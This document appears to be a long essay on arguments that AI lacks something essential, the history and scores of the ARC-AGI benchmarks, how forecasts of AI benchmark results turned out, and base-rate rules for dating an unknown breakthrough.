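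Iris van Rooij and colleagues made the much broader claim in 2024 that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. In their formal problem, a learner receives examples of situations and human behaviour, and must produce a program whose actions match what a human might do noticeably more often than chance would. They argue that a method that could always do this in a reasonable time would also solve problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve.

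Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof treats the examples as if they could follow almost any pattern, whereas human behaviour has a particular structure. A repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and allow for the fact that every learning system finds some patterns easier than others. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, which is at least some evidence that human behaviour is easier to learn than the worst case in the proof.

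### What still fails

Critics have often suspected developers of correcting the published examples without fixing the underlying weakness. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier invented various explanations for the correlation, but in March 2022 it gave the same sensible reply every time, that there was no known reason for it. OpenAI might have corrected that one question. But it had also just replaced its standard models with ones trained on human ratings of their answers, which could have improved answers to a whole class of questions. Testing the model on new questions of the same type would show which explanation was right, because correcting one example would leave the others wrong. Developers do sometimes fix only the known cases, as Waymo's short-lived fixes for construction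 zones suggest.

More than three years after his first criticisms of GPT-2, Marcus accepted in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that "lots of individual mistakes have been addressed". He blamed the remaining ones on the lack of a world model, an internal representation of how things behave over time, and he could still show elementary word problems that the models of the day got wrong. Later models solved olympiad problems, so word problems were not a lasting obstacle. His complaint about reliability has held up better. For example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues recently found that models tend to give confident answers where people withhold judgement. But unreliable answers don't show that models lack a world model, because a system with an incomplete one would also make mistakes.

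The strongest current argument concerns continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while working. After training ends, a model can use what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, but its weights stay fixed. In 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and then leave written notes for the next, so that nobody learns to play, however good the notes are. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, took the argument further in 2026. A person who spends years in a new field develops new concepts and habits of thought, and he doubts that any amount of text in a context window can replace this.

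This argument is better than a list of failed prompts because it is based on how the systems work and yields a prediction. If Byrnes is right, a model that spends a year on a job without further training should gain far less from the experience than a person would, however good its notes. But the argument is still about one method, and two ways around the limit it describes are already familiar. Writing things down removed the limit on transformers of fixed depth, and better notes might help more than Patel's comparison suggests. Developers can also keep training a model after release. The main difficulty is that new training tends to overwrite old abilities, but nobody has shown that this difficulty is permanent.

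Sceptics also disagree about whether continual learning is the missing piece. In the 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun listed continual learning among several problems that he didn't consider fundamental, and expected it to become obsolete, useless or easy once machines could learn to predict how the world behaves. Byrnes and LeCun both think that today's language models lack something essential, but a developer who followed LeCun's advice in 2022 would have set aside the problem that Byrnes now considers decisive.

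## ARC-AGI, a series of tests built to stay hard

François Chollet, who worked at Google in 2019, also thought that AI systems lacked something essential. He defined the missing ability and built a test for it, rather than collecting examples of their failures. That test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has had two successors, and by September 2026 AI systems had scored highly on all three.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

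Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it is at a task, because a developer can give a system skill through enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that work for many other things. A machine may have reached the same skill by a method that works only for chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel later gave a similar reason for not judging machines by correlations found in people.

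In simplified form, Chollet's measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already encountered. If one system needs ten times as much knowledge and experience as another to reach the same skill on the same tasks, it counts as a tenth as intelligent. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, so Chollet tried to build a test on which people and machines would start roughly equal.

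Each puzzle in the test gives about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains several kinds of small shape, and the second contains only one of them. A person might guess that the rule is to pick the largest shape, see that this fails for another pair, and notice that the answer is always the shape that appears most often. The test-taker has to choose the size of the answer grid and fill in every cell, and gets no credit if any cell is wrong.

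The puzzle requires only counting and seeing shapes as objects, which Chollet regards as close to innate in people. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one shouldn't reveal the rule of the next. If the design works, a good score depends on learning a new rule from three examples.

Chollet expected that a system with human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it to Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities. He also listed a weakness of the test, which was that nobody had yet shown that its scores predict anything outside it.

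### The record

| Version | Launch | Early score | High score | Months from launch to high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model (September 2026) | 6 |

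Three people with high IQs tried the puzzles in the first version, and every puzzle was solved by at least one of them. The winner of a 2020 competition scored 20% with a program that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later GPT-4o scored 5%. The best entry in a 2024 competition scored 53.5% with test-time training, in which the program keeps adjusting its weights while it works on the test puzzles.

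Then OpenAI's o3, a successor to the reasoning model o1, scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure they were all solvable. Reasoning models again achieved the high scores. A purpose-built model trained on artificial puzzles won the 2025 competition with 24%.

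The third version consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, according to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If a typical successful human needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI gets (h/a)² of the credit for that level, up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that finished only the first level of each five-level game, using as many actions as the human, would score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it seldom finished even the first level efficiently.

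ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of these games, but it accepted a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### What a harness does

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness sends the model each new picture of the grid, passes its chosen action to the game, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal setup, in which the model can keep notes for later turns but loses its private reasoning after every action.

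When its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI suspected that this arrangement had lowered the score. It ran the public games again with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning. The other summarises a conversation that has grown too long, instead of dropping the oldest messages as ARC Prize's harness did. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

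In September ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own way of managing context. With private reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, but 35.2% with the Standard harness. That was twice its Standard score with low-effort reasoning (17.5%). Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

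Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a mistake that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits its own coverage made. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an eightfold rise within months. The 99.9% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

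The near-zero scores of March 2026 were therefore partly, but probably not entirely, a failure of elicitation. Before launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses with access to three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such gains don't carry over to unseen games. That is too strong, because the harness worked on one of these two games, and neither was among the three available to the researchers.

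### Real progress or practice

One reading of these results is that solving each version was a real step towards generality. ARC-AGI-1 supports this reading best. Four years of ever larger language models had raised the score by five points, and then a new training method raised it by about 80. The same kind of training improved results in mathematics, programming and planning, as one would expect if they all depend on a shared ability. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to detect the arrival of this new reasoning ability. But Kambhampati's group had seen o1-preview's scores jump on disguised planning problems three months before o3's result on ARC-AGI-1.

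*Summits and Goalposts* describes models in spring 2026 as scoring near zero on the third version just as they were approaching human level on the second, which had appeared about a year earlier. We would expect such a sudden fall on a second reading, that developers aimed their training at the format. There is also direct evidence of such training. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and as of December 2024 nobody outside the company had tested a version without that training. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours green and magenta while solving a puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and no mention of ARC. It matched each number to the right colour, so it must have encountered ARC data before. But the data had been public for six years, so this doesn't prove that Google deliberately trained the model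 for the test.

The foundation believes that models overfitted to the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The private test puzzles then resemble ones the model has already practised. In 2019, Chollet wanted a test for which nobody could produce practice material at will.

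Very narrow programs can also do well. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained only on ARC puzzles. It took an hour and a half to train on one graphics card, solved 44% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles, and can do nothing else. It scored 7% on the second version. By late 2024, cheap competition programs could together reach 81% on the first version's private puzzles. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore quite likely even without any generality, which brings its likelihood ratio as evidence of generality down towards 1. The ratio is higher for o3, because OpenAI did not build it only for puzzles.

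The two readings are compatible. A model that reasons well gets more out of practice, and reasoning and practice probably both contributed to the scores on the first two versions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, called breadth of knowledge and fluid reasoning "orthogonal", or independent, because models scored over 90% in many categories of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but under 20% on ARC-AGI-2. Soon afterwards, models that were already strong on knowledge passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 as well, so the gap had shown only that models can develop one ability before the other.

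Astra's result is better evidence of generality than the earlier ones. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which reduces the value of practice. Using the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and recorded them in its own shorthand, listing objects, positions and planned changes in order. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even on games it could finish.

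The score counts only experience within the game, whereas Chollet's formula also divides by everything the system knew beforehand. Astra's training gave it far more experience than any person has. The rule that the games use only basic concepts is supposed to make that advantage irrelevant. The advantage would still matter a good deal if OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, and ARC Prize has not reported whether OpenAI did.

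Both o3 and Astra were also less cost-efficient than people. At later list prices, o3 cost $26 per puzzle with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 each. The human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they solved it. These prices don't show whether the scores reflect real progress or practice, since a general system can be expensive and Vakde's narrow one was very cheap. But they do show that a system can score high well before it is cheap enough to use instead of people.

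### The shrinking intervals

The time from launch to high scores fell from 61 months for the first version to 16 for the second and 6 for the third. These times don't by themselves show how fast the remaining gap to human intelligence is closing, or that a fourth version would last only a month or two.

The intervals depend heavily on when ARC Prize chose to release each version. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), work on the second version began in late 2021. If the foundation had released it then, and the high score had still come in July 2026, the interval would have been about four and a half years. The foundation published the puzzles only after o3 had nearly solved the first version, so developers already had the reasoning models that would later solve them. Incentives changed too, with prizes rising from $20,000 in the 2020 competition to more than $1 million in the 2024 one, and by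 then the large AI companies were also reporting their scores.

The third version's scoring rule makes progress look abrupt as well. A system that used twice as many actions as humans on a level and now uses the same number goes from 25% to 100% on that level. ARC Prize also noticed that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

The intervals measure how long developers take to overcome a weakness once somebody has turned it into a scored test, and these intervals have become short. This is weak evidence about how far away AGI is, because nobody knows how many more weaknesses there are or how long it will take to find them.

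### Running out of tests

When o3's scores came out, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't require a list of weaknesses, and people can search for unknown obstacles by trying to create such tasks. Other sceptics name one missing ability and are left without an argument when a system acquires it.

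*Summits and Goalposts* defends ARC's repeated new versions against the charge of moving the goalposts. It draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished revising a theory in ways that make new predictions from revising it only to explain away its failures. The designers of each ARC version specify in advance which ability is missing and how to measure it, so they can turn out to be wrong. ARC Prize also counts success as evidence. Before the results, it said that a perfect score on the third version would not prove AGI, and afterwards it called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

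A failed search would be informative too. Suppose some gap remains and each new test design has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that 60 independent designs all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so 60 failures in a row would be about 22 times as likely if there were no such gap. But the failures would show only that no one has devised a test that exposes a gap so far, not that such a test is impossible. The designs also have to be truly different from one another, and the calculation covers only gaps that tests of this kind could expose.

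That last condition excludes a lot. The puzzles of the first version took people about half a minute, and people who solved a game in the third usually needed around eight minutes. Tests this short can't show whether a system gets better at a job over a year, which is the ability Byrnes thinks language models lack. And 55 games are too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in a million miles of driving. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

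The criterion may also be too strict. An AI system could surpass people at nearly all useful work and still have a few odd blind spots, like the optical illusions that fool people, and someone could still write a test that exposed those blind spots.

No fourth version appears to have come out since Astra's result. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Regular people don't find either of these easy, so Chollet's criterion would not cover a test of them. The change of direction could be an early sign that the kind of test it does cover is getting harder to devise, though ARC Prize may just find the new questions more interesting.

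## How forecasts of AI test scores turned out

The best score on the third ARC test went from below 1% to above 60% in six months. Since 2021, several groups have asked forecasters to predict such scores, and enough of the target dates have passed to check their predictions. Forecasters who expect a score to rise slowly are allowing for obstacles, whether or not they can name them. If the score rises faster than they predicted, they allowed either too much for obstacles or too little for unforeseen help.

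### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Professional forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, and Hypermind combined their answers. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems from Steinhardt's own group. The best program at the time scored 6.9%, and the combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the best score by that date was 50.3%.

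The forecasters also expected 57.1% on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, but the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Scores for recognising actions in videos rose somewhat faster than forecast, but scores for recognising pictures altered to fool the program rose somewhat more slowly.

Google published the 50.3% score on the day the forecasts came due. Its model, Minerva, had extra training on mathematical text and raised the record from about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the central estimate of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic. The forecasters therefore erred more in giving a jump such a tiny probability than in their central estimate. A forecast with an 80% chance of a score near 10% and a 20% chance of one near 50% would have had much the same central estimate and been far better. A reader of Steinhardt's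 results pointed out a precedent for such a jump in LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, but this probably wasn't the main problem. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, was 90% sure that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, for a forecast without such limits. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, four years later.

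Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from the public, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

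Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check them too. He had listed possible improvements on MATH and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total. The actual gain was larger, partly because developers trained bigger models on more data, which he had forgotten to consider. He had also forgotten that a new model might be worse in some respect. The 2023 record holder, for example, had much less special training in mathematics than Minerva. He took this as a reminder to leave room for "other" in a forecast. That room has to cover unknown help as well as unknown obstacles, because a forecaster who allows only for obstacles will tend to be too pessimistic.

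### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. The tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to each of four AI results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

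| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' picture of AI. The product of the four ratios is about 65, but the results weren't independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. If one unexpected cause produced all four, the combined ratio is nearer to 3. For the same reason, the four results together may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single result that forecasters always underestimate AI.

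Some of the superforecasters' error may have come from outdated information. In the first stage, their 95th-percentile forecast for the top MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt suspects that the experts did better partly because they already knew about Minerva's score of 50%. A forecaster who doesn't know the current record will guess too low even if they judge the remaining obstacles correctly.

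Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, which is 60 times the actual figure. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

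Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules did well because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. But for AI, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate.

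### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project is a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel to forecast the top score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark drawn from programming contests. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test, the best model without external tools had solved none of these problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

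GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, but the benchmark keeps adding new problems, so scores on later sets may be lower. The sets are also small. According to a reader's comment on the report, the hard set had just 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, while 14% would mean about two. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would solve five or more out of 15 by luck in about 5% of attempts. The chance that at least one model would do so is higher, and the forecast was about the best of many models. The reader added that the four previous leaders had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had combined. The experts were still too pessimistic, but by less than the percentages suggest.

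A second miss makes luck a less likely explanation. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the 80% time horizon that AI systems would reach by the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete with an 80% success rate. The three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

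Forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Some panel members may therefore be making about the right allowance for obstacles, and the institute hopes to identify them as more questions resolve.

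### Revenue and public concern

About a year ahead, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's benchmark results and real-world effects at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

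| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
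| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. So forecasters can get AI scores about right, at least when they look only a year ahead and already expect fast progress. But the respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the danger AI poses by 2100. Accuracy about next year's scores therefore appears to be poor evidence of accuracy about the distant future.

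On the questions that weren't about benchmarks, the respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, but that doesn't fully explain the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the better figure of $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion. Customers' spending grew faster than this unusually optimistic group expected, which is some evidence against the common criticism that test scores improve much faster than usefulness.

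### Brooks's scorecard

In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about cars, AI, robots and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he writes that they held up "pretty well" and were, if anything, a little too optimistic, though he thinks many readers found them very pessimistic in 2018.

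Brooks's forecasts about robots have done best. He predicted that before 2028 there would be no robot in service that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, and none that could help elderly people wash and get out of bed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), published mid-year, he marked both predictions correct 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either kind of robot.

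Most of his predictions have this "no earlier than" form, so a late arrival can't make them wrong. He will be right about the parcel robot whether it comes in 2029 or never. His record is good evidence against the companies that promised early dates, but it can't show whether he allowed enough time for obstacles. His predictions with deadlines are riskier. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, which became impossible in January, when Blue Origin paused its flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon. That obstacle was a change in the company's priorities, which a list of engineering problems would not have included.

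Brooks's marking of his own predictions is open to dispute. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Most passengers would say that Waymo has offered this for years. Brooks has a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but fall short of what companies promised. Waymo is his main example, because remote staff can give its cars instructions. That is a fair description of Waymo, but another judge could mark the prediction as far too pessimistic.

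He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, but admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the date. A strict judge could object that language models are a form of deep learning. Gary Marcus also graded his own predictions, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct.

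Both men also chose what to predict. One of Brooks's biggest surprises was how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew, from 46 to 582 in eight years. This surprise doesn't count against him because he had made no prediction about it.

### Which questions get asked

The same kind of selection affects the larger exercises. Organisers need questions that someone can settle on a known date, and benchmark scores suit this well. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argued in May 2026 that designers of new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four properties: that the tasks use only text, take little time, are easy to grade, and are still done better by human experts. The first three also make a task suitable for the kind of trial-and-error training that worked for games and mathematics. So the scores that are easiest to ask about tend to measure the abilities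 with the fewest obstacles, and forecasters who are too pessimistic about those scores may be about right, or even too optimistic, about other abilities.

A benchmark meant to test real work can still leave out much of the difficulty. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and few things to do in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A model that beats the human baseline on RE-Bench may still be unable to run a research project.

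Broader questions come closer to what people want to know, but they are harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported a 28% chance of slow progress after the expert panel judged slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. A critic pointed out that the question had asked which scenario would match reality best, not whether it would come true, and the institute agreed to correct the report. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a prediction made that January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecaster thought she had been proved wrong, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the general problem as slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes.

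Test scores leave much uncertain about when AGI will arrive. The panel's question defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, expects it in 2050. The experts' forecasts for programming contests were too low, which is some reason to think that 2050 is too late. But a system must meet the standard in every occupation, so the date depends on whichever necessary ability comes last. If nine of ten necessary abilities arrive five years early, but the tenth, which no benchmark measures, still arrives last and on schedule, AGI will arrive no sooner.

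## Dating an unknown breakthrough from elapsed time or computing power

If nobody has identified an obstacle, no benchmark measures progress on it, so forecasters have no scores to extrapolate. Some instead use facts that are available whatever the obstacle turns out to be, such as how long people have waited for a breakthrough or how much computing power they have. The simplest rule uses only the length of the wait.

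### A rule with one input

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's lifetime (Gott 1993, *Nature*). This gave a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. The Wall's remaining life would be three times its age at the start of that half and a third of its age at the end. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

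The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose a wait has lasted s years and will last T years in all. If the present moment is equally likely to be anywhere in the wait, the fraction s/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait ends within another t years if T is at most s + t, which means that s/T is at least s/(s + t). Therefore:

chance that the wait ends within t more years = 1 − s/(s + t) = t/(s + t)

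However long people have already waited for a breakthrough, there is thus a 50% chance that it will arrive before the wait doubles and a 25% chance that it will arrive before the wait grows by a third.

People often call this Lindy's law, but that name also covers a slightly different rule. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, the law is that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to the present age. Under Gott's rule, the median remaining wait equals the time elapsed, but the average is infinite because extremely long waits are too likely. If the average remaining wait equals the time elapsed, s, the chance of an end within t years is 1 − (s/(s + t))². After a nine-year wait, a forecast of "another nine years" therefore implies a 44% chance of an end within three years if nine years is the average, but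 25% if it is the median under Gott's rule.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves points out that Gott's derivation works only for someone who doesn't know how long the wait has lasted. Once they know this, the forecast depends on how common waits of each length are. For example, a US president who has served seven years must normally leave within about a year, but Gott's rule gives this only a 1/8 chance.

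Caves calculates the chance that a wait that has already lasted s years will last another t years by dividing the share of waits longer than s + t by the share longer than s. This agrees with Gott's rule only if the share of waits longer than T is proportional to 1/T, so that half the waits that reach ten years also reach twenty, and half of those reach forty. Caves concludes that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale. His example is the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win, while assuming that every team had the same chance each year gave 26%.

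In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports that his formula was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, close to the expected 95%. But the formula predicted only that each leader's remaining time in office would be between 1/39 and 39 times the time already served. Caves would also expect it to succeed for a large group observed on an arbitrary day, since most leaders are neither at the very start nor the very end of their time in office. This success doesn't make the formula a good forecast for a particular leader whose record is available.

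The rule is easier to defend for scientific breakthroughs, because nobody knows a typical waiting time for them. Even then, it describes a forecaster's ignorance rather than a known pattern in research.

### Nine years since the transformer

Scott Alexander, who bet on the image generators, applies the rule to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He is answering people who think AGI must be far off because language models lack something essential that only a new paradigm can supply. He accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument and asks how long it might take. The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a breakthrough of similar importance a 3/(9 + 3) = 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. If AGI needs something as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

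This is a good reply to anyone who infers a long delay merely from the need for a new paradigm. The percentages themselves are less secure, because they depend on which past breakthroughs count. In Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, events arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate. If S events have occurred in T years, starting with the first of them, their recommended formula is:

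chance of another event within t years = 1 − (T/(T + t))^S

With one event, this is Gott's rule. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes deep learning in 2010 and the multi-layer perceptron in 1967. Starting the count in 2010 gives two events in 16 years and a 59% chance of another within nine years. Starting in 1967 gives three events in 59 years and a 35% chance of another within nine years, but only 14% within three. Alexander could reply that there are far more AI researchers now than in the 1970s, so the 43-year wait for deep learning is a poor guide. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the assumption of a constant rate.

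A breakthrough as important as the transformer might also fail to supply the missing ability. If it had a 50% chance of supplying that ability, the chance that the next breakthrough both arrives within three years and solves the problem would be 12.5%.

Alexander thinks AI companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. If so, companies haven't searched seriously in the nine years since 2017, and that period is weak evidence of how long a search would take. A serious search might be quick, but it might not begin until language models stop improving.

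### Would progress resume at the old pace?

Alexander expects that if language models stop improving, companies will spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have. A new paradigm will then most likely start where the old one stopped and continue "at the same rate". Extrapolating today's progress would therefore give roughly the right date for AGI even if language models can't reach it.

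A graph of the best results can make this look truer than it is. A new method appears on such a graph only once it has overtaken the old one, so it always seems to start where its predecessor stopped. Alexander's own list dates neural networks to the 1950s, but for decades other methods had better results on most such graphs.

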